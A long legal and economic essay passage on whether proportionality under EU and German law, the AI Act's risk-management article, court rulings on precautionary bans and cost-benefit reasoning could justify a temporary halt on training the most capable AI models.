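The adopted Article 9 is a compromise. Providers of high-risk systems have to remove or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers should also achieve "an appropriate balance" in how they carry out the requirements. The phrase "as far as technically feasible" comes from the Parliament, which had also wanted providers to weigh safety measures against a system's potential benefits, but the final article does not include that instruction.

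This omission supports Ebers's description of the Act but makes his remedy harder to defend. He wants officials to apply the Act as if it required weighing risks against benefits. Critics could reply that lawmakers were presented with wording on benefits and did not adopt it.

The Act's treatment of probability has a similar history. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted risk management to cover only the risks "most likely to occur". That would have excluded unlikely disasters, however severe. The adopted Act instead requires providers to analyse reasonably foreseeable risks, which can include unlikely ones.

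In *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Fabian Teichmann tries to fit precaution and proportionality into one scheme. He divides risks into three bands, borrowed from safety engineering. The law bans the worst risks as intolerable, which he regards as precaution in practice. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if providers reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. The lowest risks need little or no regulation. He disagrees with Ebers about benefits, because he thinks a provider can defend a remaining risk as acceptable by showing that safeguards and benefits outweigh it, though the word "acceptable" allows either reading.

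The scheme works well for ordinary products, but it leads to two conflicting answers for a danger that nobody knows how to remove. Teichmann writes that if even the best available measures cannot make a risk acceptable, the system should stay out of use. Later, discussing an AI system that balances an electricity grid and has a rare fault nobody can fix, he suggests that the provider might call the risk acceptable until someone finds a solution. That may be sensible for a rare power cut, but for a model that might escape human control, it would make the lack of a solution a reason to go ahead.

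### What this means for the exclusion claim

If Ebers is right that the AI Act leaves out benefits, the exclusion claim is weaker. EU lawmakers were bound by proportionality, yet they banned some practices and put heavy duties on others without letting each developer offset the risk with benefits. A company could not escape one of these bans by promising to cure cancer. Proportionality, at least as the lawmakers applied it, therefore does not require every restriction to allow for such benefits.

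The company could still challenge the law itself. Ebers quotes the Court of Justice's formula, under which the disadvantages of a prohibition "must not be disproportionate to the aims pursued". Lost medical advances are a disadvantage, so they could count in that challenge even if Article 9 leaves them out.

The Commission could also give benefits more weight without a new law. It can issue guidelines on the Act and amend parts of it, including the list of high-risk uses and the threshold for models with systemic risk. Ebers urges it to use these powers for that purpose.

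His other main demand, that officials base risk categories on sufficient empirical evidence, would matter more for a halt. He criticises lawmakers for relying on public consultations and political compromise. Researchers can collect that evidence for hiring software by comparing the applicants it accepts and rejects, but they can't do so for extinction. If the Commission adopted this standard for every kind of danger, an unprecedented catastrophe might never qualify for strict rules, even if a halt had almost no downside.

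## How courts have treated uncertain and unlikely dangers

Judges have often had to decide how much evidence a government needs before it restricts something that may be dangerous. The cases concern beef, antibiotics, pesticides, nuclear power and a physics experiment that a complainant thought might destroy the Earth. Although none is about AI, they are good evidence on whether courts applying proportionality strike down precautionary measures.

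### How closely EU judges look

In *Fedesa* (1990), makers and distributors of veterinary medicines challenged the European ban on giving growth hormones to cattle, the policy that later led to the WTO dispute. They argued that the hormones were safe and the ban excessive. The Court of Justice upheld the ban, reasoning that lawmakers have to make political choices in this field, so judges should strike down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim.

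Suppose a parliament bans a sweetener because studies in mice link it to cancer. A judge who thinks a warning label would have been wiser must still uphold the ban, because a reasonable parliament could prefer a ban. She could strike it down if the studies had tested a different sweetener.

This standard weakens one of the better arguments for the exclusion claim, that a halt on AI would fail the necessity step if a judge assumed monitoring works equally well. A company challenging an EU halt would have to show that lawmakers were plainly wrong to doubt its monitoring, which would be very hard if nobody can safely test the monitoring against a catastrophe.

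Judges look more closely at how officials reached a decision, checking whether they obtained scientific advice, considered the relevant facts and gave reasons. A government can lose on these points even if the measure is sensible.

### Beef, antibiotics and bees

In March 1996, scientists advising the British government reported ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, in unusually young people. They had no direct evidence of the cause but thought the most likely explanation was exposure to cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". A week later the European Commission banned exports of British cattle, beef and derived products to any country.

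The British government challenged the EU's 1996 ban on British beef exports directly in the Court of Justice (C-180/96), and the National Farmers' Union challenged it through the English courts (C-157/96). The Court upheld the ban in both cases in 1998. It held that when a risk to health is uncertain, the EU institutions may act before they know how real or serious it is. The Court also gave lost exports little weight against the risk of a fatal disease.

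Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, suggest that the authorities considered the consequences too severe to accept even the slightest chance of them. That probably overstates what the case shows, because the scientists thought the link with beef was likely. The ban was a strong measure against a danger that was uncertain but not improbable.

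The evidence was weaker in *Pfizer* (T-13/99). Farmers used to add small amounts of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that related medicines would stop working. In 1998 the EU's Council withdrew permission for four of these additives, including virginiamycin, which Pfizer made.

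In 2002 the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, upheld the Council's ban on virginiamycin. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had not found that the drug posed an immediate risk to public health, but the Council had relied on other reports and on new Danish research. The court held that officials could depart from their advisers' opinion if they gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

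The court also set a minimum standard of evidence. A precautionary measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. The data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, but they do not have to be conclusive or prove that the harm will occur.

The WTO's judges took a similar view of purely theoretical uncertainty in the hormones case, so a government defending a halt on AI would again need evidence for at least some steps towards a catastrophe. In *Pfizer*, scientists had evidence for some steps, such as the spread of resistance among animals, and disagreed about the rest. They also knew from hospitals what resistant bacteria do to patients, whereas nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe.

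Pfizer also complained that nobody had properly weighed the ban's costs against its benefits. The court accepted that cost-benefit analysis is a form of proportionality in risk-management cases, but it did not require every cost and benefit to be measured on a single scale. It gave public health priority over economic considerations and accepted that this could cause some companies substantial losses. It also mattered that farmers could raise animals without the additives.

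Courts took the same approach in upholding the EU's restrictions on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, against a challenge from the manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta. In 2013 the European Food Safety Authority found that some uses of three neonicotinoids posed a high acute risk to bees, and that it lacked the data to reach a conclusion about other uses. The Commission then banned most uses on crops that attract bees.

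The General Court dismissed Bayer's case in 2018 (T-429/13), and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in 2021 (C-499/18 P). The Commission had approved these products years earlier. It was enough that newer knowledge undermined the earlier finding that they were acceptable, and the Commission did not have to prove that they were harming bees. The Court of Justice added that an exhaustive risk assessment cannot be required before precautionary action, because precaution is meant for situations in which science cannot yet provide one.

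This last point matters for AI because a company cannot defeat a precautionary measure merely by pointing out gaps in the risk assessment. But the Commission did have an agency's finding of high risk for some uses, so the case does not show what would happen if every part of an assessment were uncertain.

### Two measures that failed

On the day it ruled against Bayer, the General Court largely annulled the Commission's restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, in a case brought by its maker, BASF Agro (T-584/13). The danger was again to bees, and the food safety agency had found a high acute risk from treated maize seed. But the Commission's own guidelines on precaution required it to examine the consequences of acting and of not acting, and it had not done so.

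The Commission could have met this requirement fairly easily. Officials have to inform themselves about the likely effects, good and bad, and take them into account. The court did not ask for a precise economic calculation, and it accepted that officials need not put exact figures on effects if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The Commission had done enough in Bayer's case, but in BASF's it had no assessment to show the judges.

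A government that cannot estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe could therefore still pass this test. It would have to weigh lost investment, delayed medicines and the possible reaction of rival countries against the danger of carrying on. A government that hurriedly ordered a halt after a frightening incident, without weighing these, could lose its case even if the danger was real.

The other failure, *Artegodan* (T-74/00), concerned obesity medicines containing amphetamine-like appetite suppressants, whose side effects had worried regulators for years. In 1996 the EU's committee on medicines concluded that they could stay on the market under certain conditions. In 1999 it reversed its view, mainly because doctors now thought obesity drugs should work over the long term. The Commission ordered member states to withdraw the drugs.

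The General Court annulled the decisions in 2002. It held that the Commission lacked the power to make them, and that in any case a new medical consensus did not justify withdrawal without new data on the drugs themselves. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2003, ruling only on the question of power.

The same judgment recognised precaution as a general principle of EU law. As Bourguignon notes, it required authorities to put public health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests, but the drug makers still won. The judges did not find in either case that the danger was too unlikely to justify the burden.

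A company could cite *Artegodan* if a government withdrew approval for a type of AI model only because experts had become more cautious, without any new evidence. The case should matter less for a first decision, or where a new experiment had prompted the withdrawal.

### Fifteen decisions compared

These cases are famous partly because lawyers find them interesting, so they may not be typical. Garnett and Parsons tried to be more systematic. They searched the EU's legal database for the phrase "precautionary principle" and found it in 40 directives, 32 regulations, 41 regulatory decisions and 109 court judgments. They narrowed the judgments to 35 disputes between member states and the EU, then chose 15 cases for close study, made up of eight laws, three decisions by the Council or Commission and four judgments.

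They rated each case by the severity of the possible harm, the evidence required and the strictness of the response. "Weak" precaution needs firm evidence and favours managing a risk, while "strong" precaution accepts thin evidence and may lead to a ban. They rated three of the eight laws strong, three moderate and two weak. Of the seven decisions and judgments, they rated five weak, one weak to moderate, and one, the beef case, moderate to strong.

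The judgments rated as weak were all cases that a national government lost, so these ratings may not show that courts are much more sceptical of precaution than lawmakers are. Denmark and the Netherlands had restricted foods with added vitamins, and Germany wanted to keep its own stricter classification of mineral wool. The Court of Justice tends to be suspicious when one country's rule blocks goods that others allow, because the rule may protect local producers instead of consumers. It does not review the EU's own legislation in the same way.

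An AI halt ordered by the EU would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than a ban by a single member state. The state would have to show a real risk through a detailed assessment, and a general worry about advanced AI might not be enough.

At least one of the ratings looks mistaken. Garnett and Parsons list a 2008 Council decision on antimicrobial treatments for poultry carcasses as the rejection of a product ban. The Council rejected a proposal to allow the treatments, so the restriction stayed in place. Counting that decision as precautionary would slightly reduce the contrast with the laws.

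Garnett and Parsons acknowledge limits to their study. They chose cases to illustrate different situations, not at random, so the ratings can't show how often precaution prevails. They also left out challenges by companies, which excluded *Pfizer* and *Artegodan*. Syngenta, which was fighting the neonicotinoid restrictions in court, supported the research, though Garnett and Parsons state that the views are their own.

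Their most useful finding for AI is that, in the cases they studied, authorities tended to require less evidence when the threat to human health was severe. If that holds more widely, precautions against an AI catastrophe should need less proof than restrictions on vitamins in breakfast cereal. But the pattern rests heavily on the beef case, in which people were already dying.

### The reactor at Kalkar

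German judges have had to deal with improbable disasters more directly, in cases about nuclear power. In 1972 the authorities issued the first building permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Fast breeders produce plutonium as well as electricity. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued, and the case reached Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether parliament had regulated fast breeder reactors precisely enough. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution that current science and technology made necessary, and the judges found this sufficient. The law could permit a reactor even if nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty, but the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the possible consequences, the lower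 it had to be.

The danger that remains is called residual risk. Roßnagel and Hentschel (2012), in *The legalities of a nuclear shutdown*, explain that the court used "practical reason" to decide which dangers fall into this category. The disaster must appear practically impossible under the best available science. Any uncertainty beyond that point comes from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens have to bear it. The court reasoned that a state that insisted on absolute safety would have to forbid most technology.

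This supports permission less than it may seem to, because citizens have to accept the residual risk only once the state has required the best possible protection. Also, if credible experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, it would be hard to call it practically impossible.

The court did not give a number for an acceptable probability. Roßnagel and Hentschel infer that the state may tolerate only dangers that nobody has recognised, and must reduce a danger once someone identifies it. That is a stricter reading than the judgment requires. The judges wrote of keeping the probability of an accident as low as possible, so they seem to have accepted that some small known probability would remain.

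The judges also left the assessment to politicians. Parliament and the government are responsible for uncertain decisions, and judges have no legal standard for substituting their own assessment. If new dangers emerged later, parliament would again have a duty to act. The judges were partly reassured that Kalkar was only a prototype, which would help parliament decide in the 1990s whether to use the technology widely. A prototype AI model might be less reassuring, because a catastrophe could start with the prototype.

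In practice, German courts rarely stopped a reactor. Winter (2013), who worked as a lawyer in this litigation, reports in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* that judges dismissed most of the lawsuits and that higher courts usually overturned the rulings plaintiffs won. At Wyhl, on the Upper Rhine, a local court held that the pressure vessel needed a concrete shell in case it burst. Higher courts ruled that this precaution was excessive.

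Political opposition, rather than the lawsuits, kept both plants from operating. Public protest led the state government to abandon Wyhl. Industry finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but according to Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* (1992), it never received an operating licence, because the party governing the state had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in 1991 without producing any electricity.

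### A machine that might end the world

Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, reached full power, a few people warned that it could create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. According to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*, the European Court of Human Rights refused to block the launch in 2008, while a claim based on the right to life was still pending.

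A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the collider, went to the German courts. She thought that in the worst case the planet might have less than five years left. She wanted Germany, as a member of the organisation that runs the collider, to press for a limit on its energy until an experiment had disproved the warning. This would have been a strong precaution against an extinction that most experts considered impossible.

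The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear her complaint, but first it set out a standard that strongly favours precaution. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Disaster on an apocalyptic scale must be practically excluded. If there is an intelligible possibility of such a disaster, and scientists are discussing it or at least cannot rule it out completely, the state must take suitable precautions and end any involvement of its own in the dangerous activity.

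The woman did not meet this standard because, as *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported, the judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". Part of her theory had never been published or worked out. Even the few scientists on her side claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Most physicists thought the premises of those models were false, and pointed out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harming the Earth.

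She could not make up for this by pointing to the size of the harm. The judges held that even someone warning of the destruction of the Earth must explain at least a conceivable connection between the experiment and the disaster. Otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a catastrophe to fit it, and officials could not tell warnings worth investigating from mere prophecies.

This is a sound answer to the common worry that precaution lets a large enough imagined harm justify anything. But it concerns how well someone explains a danger, so it leaves room for dangers that are merely improbable. A warning about AI would probably do better than the one about black holes. Leading researchers have published accounts of how AI systems could escape human control, and scientists are seriously discussing them. And nothing like the cosmic ray evidence shows that the feared event has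 already happened many times without harm.

A court that accepted such a warning would still be unlikely to order a halt, because testing and supervision might count as suitable precautions. It would also leave the assessment of disputed science to the government, as the judges did in the collider case. A government that trained the most capable models itself would be in a weaker position, because the order mentions a duty to stop where the state contributes to the danger. Even that is uncertain, because three judges wrote the order and did not need these remarks to reject the complaint.

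A higher administrative court in Münster also ruled against the claim. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that the court relied on the 2003 and 2008 safety reports by CERN, the organisation that runs the collider. In effect, the judges trusted the body whose experiment was in dispute, which they could do fairly safely because outside physicists agreed with CERN. A court that relied on an AI company's own safety report would have less reason for confidence if independent experts disagreed.

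### When parliament acts without proof

Nine months after the collider order, the same court decided a case in which parliament had chosen to be cautious. The state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged federal rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of the fields where farmers grow them and liability for contaminating a neighbour's harvest. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), holding that parliament could regulate without scientific proof that the crops were dangerous because their long-term effects were still unclear.

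So a citizen who wanted the state to act had to substantiate her fear, while a parliament could act without proof. The two rulings are consistent because in both the judges left uncertain science to the politicians, which protects strict and relaxed governments equally.

The most important test of a strong measure was the German constitutional court's 2016 ruling on the country's nuclear phase-out. Germany had decided in 2002 to give up nuclear power gradually, after an agreement with the energy companies. In late 2010 a new government extended the life of the reactors by an average of 12 years. Within months of a tsunami wrecking the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, the German parliament cancelled the extension and, for the first time, set a fixed date by which each reactor had to close. Energy companies challenged this in court, arguing among other things that it violated their right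 to property.

In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. It found that reducing the residual risk of nuclear power was a legitimate aim and that closing reactors sooner was a suitable way to do it. Cancelling the extension of reactors' operating lives took a great deal from the companies, but the court found it proportionate because it considerably reduced a risk to life and health.

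The judges accepted this even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors. They held that an event that changes only the public's awareness of a risk may carry weight in judging a high-risk technology. Kersten (2012) notes in *A Farewell to Residual Risk* that the government's ethics commission had reasoned the same way, since more people now saw a large accident as a real possibility. German law differs sharply here from *Artegodan*, where a change in expert opinion without new data could not justify withdrawing a drug.

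This ruling is strong evidence against the claim that proportionality clauses rule out strong precaution against unlikely catastrophes. A parliament shut down a whole industry to prevent an unlikely disaster, companies challenged the shutdown as disproportionate, and the court upheld most of what parliament had done.

The nuclear exit differs from a halt on AI in important ways, though. Reactors had melted down before, and other power stations could replace the electricity. The companies did not challenge the 2002 decision to leave nuclear power, so the judges ruled only on speeding up the exit. Kersten asks how urgent the danger can have been if the last reactors were to run for another decade. That slow timetable made the law easier to defend, but a halt on AI would be of little use if it took ten years to begin.

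The companies won on two points. Two of them could no longer use up the electricity allowances they had received in 2002 in return for accepting the phase-out. Others might have invested in their plants between December 2010 and March 2011, relying on the extension that parliament then withdrew. The Federal Constitutional Court ordered parliament to correct both faults by June 2018, and found in 2020 that parliament had still not done so. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion.

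Roßnagel and Hentschel had predicted in 2012 that the companies would probably get no compensation, so even well-informed lawyers got this part wrong. A government that encouraged investment in AI data centres and then halted the most advanced work might also have to pay compensation. In that case, proportionality would not forbid the halt but would make it more expensive.

### Protecting freedom after 2030

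In March 2021 the German constitutional court used proportionality against a government that had done too little, finding part of its climate law unconstitutional. The law set yearly limits on emissions only up to 2030, and a group of mostly young people, some of them from Bangladesh and Nepal, had challenged it. The judges did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect life and health, because its measures were not completely inadequate.

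Germany could release only a limited amount of carbon dioxide if it was to do its share in meeting its temperature goal, and the law would have let people use up most of it by 2030. The state would then have had to cut emissions so fast that it would restrict almost every part of life, since nearly everything people do still causes emissions. The judges held that proportionality requires lawmakers to spread such burdens fairly over time. Parliament then raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

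A similar argument is possible for AI. If governments let companies build ever more capable models without limits, a later government might have to impose emergency controls on computing that restrict everyone. Moderate limits now could then be the more proportionate choice. Counting those later restrictions as a burden on freedom would help correct the tilt towards permission.

But the climate ruling depended on an estimate of how much carbon was left to emit. Nobody can estimate how much further AI can develop before harsh controls become necessary, or whether they ever will. The judges also ordered only a longer-term plan. The equivalent for AI might be a law that sets out in advance what evidence would trigger a halt.

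In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland, too, had not done enough about climate change. Courts can therefore compel governments to act, but these cases concerned a danger on which scientists broadly agree.

### What a halt on AI would face in court

Together, the rulings suggest that an EU-wide halt could survive a challenge if lawmakers could cite scientific support for the danger, had considered the consequences of acting and not acting, and were willing to review the measure. They would not need to agree on a probability, but a bare possibility would not be enough, since the judges in *Pfizer* and the collider case both required more than speculation.

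A company that objects to the AI Act may have to wait for a decision against it, such as a fine, before it can argue in court that the rule behind the decision is disproportionate. The deadline for challenging the law directly in the EU courts passed little more than two months after its publication in July 2024, and a company would also have had to show that the law affected it individually, which few can do. A national court can also refer the question of proportionality to the Court of Justice.

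Court rulings fit the claim that proportionality tilts against strong precaution better than the claim that it rules such precaution out, but only in part. Judges usually let a parliament's decision stand, whether it acts or does nothing. If it acts, the affected companies may receive compensation, but if it does nothing, a citizen who wanted protection gets nothing. Once lawmakers have decided on a halt, the law does not make it much harder to defend than inaction, but it gives them little reason to decide on one.

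Court cases also cover only the measures that governments adopted. If officials drop a proposed halt because their lawyers expect to lose, no judge rules on it. Proportionality could therefore limit precaution more than the judgments suggest, especially where officials overestimate how strict the courts will be.

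## Whether a balance can register a very small chance of catastrophe

Lawmakers who consider a halt still have to weigh its costs and benefits themselves. Lawyers and economists do this differently and can reach opposite answers on the same facts.

Suppose a government is considering a one-year halt on training the most capable AI models. Its advisers put the chance that this training leads to human extinction at 1 in 1,000. Companies could keep selling their existing models.

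### Balancing with a formula

Critics such as the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas think that balancing has no rational standards. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy replied in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) that judges already grade the things they weigh and give reasons for the grades. For instance, Germany's constitutional court treated compulsory health warnings as a light burden on tobacco companies and the danger of smoking as grave, so the warnings were plainly proportionate. Alexy added that a total ban on tobacco would be a serious burden.

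Alexy put this kind of reasoning into what he calls the weight formula. Each side of the balance gets a score:

score = intensity × weight × reliability

Intensity is how badly an interest suffers. That interest is the companies' freedom if the government acts, or people's lives if it does not. Weight is how much the interest matters in general. Each is scored 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability is 1 if the factual assumptions are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. A measure is disproportionate if its burden scores higher than its benefit.

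Suppose life has a weight of 4 and the freedom to do business a weight of 2. The halt is certain to impose a serious burden, while the danger rests on assumptions that are not evidently false but have no stronger support than that.

| | Intensity | Weight | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives at risk if the government does nothing | 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Companies' freedom under a halt | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
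| Companies' freedom under a duty to test | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The halt fails by 8 to 4, while the duty to test results in a tie. A measure passes if there is a tie. Borowski explains in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that the state need only avoid acting disproportionately, so the legislature may choose either way. Under ACA-Europe's wording, the benefit has to exceed the harm, so the duty to test would fail too.

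The government's lawyers could dispute two of the grades. If they persuaded a judge that the danger is plausible, its score would rise to 8 and the halt would tie. Or they could argue that the halt is only a moderate burden, because a tobacco ban would end a whole business, while a one-year halt would leave existing models on sale. That would lower the burden's score to 4, again producing a tie. Changing a single grade on either side can therefore decide whether the halt is lawful.

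The formula may also weigh against precaution when a danger is uncertain. Alexy holds that the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual basis must be. When the German court upheld the ban on cannabis, it accepted that lawmakers' assumptions about the drug's dangers were uncertain but "maintainable", which Alexy scores at 1/2. The burden on users was certain. If the two interests have equal weight, even the gravest danger then scores only half as much as a serious burden, so Alexy infers that the court must have considered the ban a moderate burden at most. The same applies to an AI halt, because doubt about the danger lowers the danger's score but not the burden's.

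### A scale with a top and a bottom

Reliability measures how well people know the facts, not how likely the harm is. Suppose astronomers knew that an asteroid had exactly a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Their calculation would be fully reliable, so the danger would score 4 × 4 × 1 = 16, twice the score for the halt. But an asteroid with a known one-in-a-billion chance would also score 16, which seems absurd. A judge could avoid this by treating a small chance of death as a less intense harm, but Alexy's article does not explain how to do so, and the formula therefore accounts for uncertainty about the facts better than it accounts for small probabilities.

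It handles very large harms badly too. A disaster that killed a million people would surely get the top grade for intensity, and extinction can't get a higher one, although it would kill about 8,200 times as many people. Alexy also describes a finer scale with nine grades, from 1 to 256, but it still puts both disasters at 256.

He stops there because judges must be able to explain their grades, and nobody would understand a grade such as "seriously slightly moderate". This is sensible for the cases he had in mind, such as a magazine's insult to a disabled army officer. But with an AI catastrophe, it has the odd result that a lawyer gains nothing by proving that the danger is extinction and not merely a million deaths.

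The scale's minimum value favours precaution. Reliability can't fall below 1/4, so a far-fetched danger to life scores as much as a fairly worrying one, as long as nobody can call it evidently false. It would tie with any moderate burden on business. With nine grades, the minimum drops to 1/256, and more depends on the evidence. The halt then survives if reliability is at least 1/16, the middle grade, assuming that life and extinction both get 256, the halt gets 256 for intensity, and the freedom to do business gets 16, the value Borowski uses in an example about power stations.

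Borowski also notes that a judge may add up several interests on the same side. The government could add the interests of future generations to those of people alive now. The companies could reply by citing the interests of patients who would have to wait longer for new medicines. That harm is easier to document, so a judge might give it the higher grade for reliability.

No court would do this calculation. Alexy writes that the real premises are judgments and that the numbers only illustrate them. The exercise is useful because it shows which judgments decide the case, and none of them is about whether extinction is worse than other disasters.

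### The same halt in money

Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on how much a loss can count. Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, that each life is worth $1 million, and that a one-year halt costs $1.1 trillion, roughly 1% of annual world output. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everyone is then an expected loss of $8.2 trillion, so the halt is worth its cost if it removes at least about 13% of that risk (1.1 ÷ 8.2).

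So the halt that failed the lawyer's formula by two to one may pass the economist's test easily. But the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Expected loss from the danger | Share of the risk the halt must remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.2 trillion | 13% |
| Each life is worth $10 million | $82 trillion | 1.3% |
| The chance is 1 in 100 | $82 trillion | 1.3% |
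| The chance is 1 in 10,000 | $0.82 trillion | The halt never pays |
| The delay costs $5 trillion | $8.2 trillion | 61% |
| The delay also costs a million patients their lives | $8.2 trillion | 26% |

American agencies value a life at around $10 million. A figure of $1 million is lower because most people live in poorer countries and can pay less for safety. Many people would find this way of valuing lives offensive, and applying the American figure to everyone would make the estimated benefit of the halt ten times larger.

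The last column is the hardest to fill in, because a halt in one country may remove little of the risk if others carry on. Even a worldwide halt only postpones the danger unless someone uses the year to make the models safer. Postponement alone still has some value. If $1 million buys forty more years of life, each year is worth $25,000, and delaying a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction by one year is worth about $205 billion to the people alive today, less than a fifth of what the halt costs.

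### Ordinary analysis of extraordinary risks

Governments already use this method for road safety and pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, counting only American lives. They proposed a package of measures, such as better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases and AI safety research, and projected that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

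They expected the package to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average, that would save 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Even after they discounted it by 7% a year for ten years, a harsh assumption, the benefit was $646 billion. About 80% of it would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument does not depend on any duty to future generations.

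The estimate of 0.1 points is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That is plausible, but still a guess. If the right number were 0.05 points, the benefit on their most cautious assumptions would fall to $323 billion, less than the package would cost. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which makes the benefit more than five times the cost.

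The package contains no halt and would put up to $10 billion into AI research and governance, so the calculation supports cheap precautions much more clearly than strong ones. Shulman and Thornley also consider a hypothetical measure that costs $1 trillion and removes 0.1 points of risk. On their conservative figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. The halt in the example costs about as much and could remove at most 0.1 points, so it might fail a cost-benefit test if one government paid for it alone, while an international agreement would pass.

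### Growth against extinction

Shulman and Thornley treat the cost of safety as money spent, but the loss from a halt is mostly growth that never happens. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how large a chance of extinction such growth could justify. He imagines an AI that raises living standards by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year of use. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, so a 1% chance of death is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If the yearly chance is 2%, the loss is 12%, and they should shut it down immediately.

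If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, the right time to stop comes later. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. In Jones's model, people should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the value of extra goods falls slowly, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer but have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls faster, which is also a common assumption in economics, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance. Economists disagree about which assumption is right, and the choice changes the acceptable risk by a factor of eight.

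There is an exception if AI also lengthens people's lives. Its benefits and dangers are then measured in the same units, and extra years do not lose value the way extra goods do. Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking in that case, which strengthens the case of those who think regulators undercount benefits.

If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, as in the worked example, the danger in Jones's model is equivalent to losing only 0.6% of a year's consumption, so giving up 10% growth to avoid it would not be worthwhile. But Jones chose the yearly risks for illustration and calls them "completely made up". His model also assumes that the economy does not grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, allowed for growth from other sources and found that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. He also added the option of pausing to work on safety. In 2025 Houlden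 reported an error in his code and found that, for some settings, pausing was the best choice after all.

Jones (2025) assumes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that companies will develop AI, and asks what a society should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. His main case has a 1% chance of extinction, which spending could halve. The optimal amount in his model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

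That figure looks too high. On his numbers, it would cost each American about $134,000 over the decade and reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The model seems to compare ten years of benefits with one year of costs. The general argument still holds if money can buy safety cheaply, but the recommended percentages need correcting.

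Jones also reports that the best amount for a society to spend is zero if the chance of extinction is 0.1%, as in the worked example, and the other assumptions stay the same. He assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. A halt that removed 13% of the risk for 1% of one year's output would be far more cost-effective than any spending in his model, and a government would need a good reason to believe that a halt could achieve this.

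### When the worst cases dominate

All these calculations use one number for the chance of catastrophe, but possible disasters vary in size. If each tenfold increase in harm makes a disaster twenty times less likely, larger disasters add less and less to the expected loss, and an analyst can ignore the most extreme. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only five times less likely, each larger size adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total depends on where the analyst stops counting. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

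In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might have this feature. Scientists have too little data to know how quickly the probability of extreme warming declines, and that uncertainty alone raises the probability they should give to it. Like many economists, he also assumed that losses of welfare grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions make the expected loss infinite, so people should give up almost anything to avoid it. Weitzman did not take the infinite result literally. He thought analysts would have to cap the loss, and that their results might then depend mostly on the cap they chose.

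William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate policy, replied that the result holds only in the special case where there is a fat tail and ruin is assumed to be infinitely bad. A society that believed ruin was infinitely bad would pay unlimited sums to prevent an infinitesimal chance of it, and no society behaves that way. Without that assumption about ruin, ordinary analysis often works.

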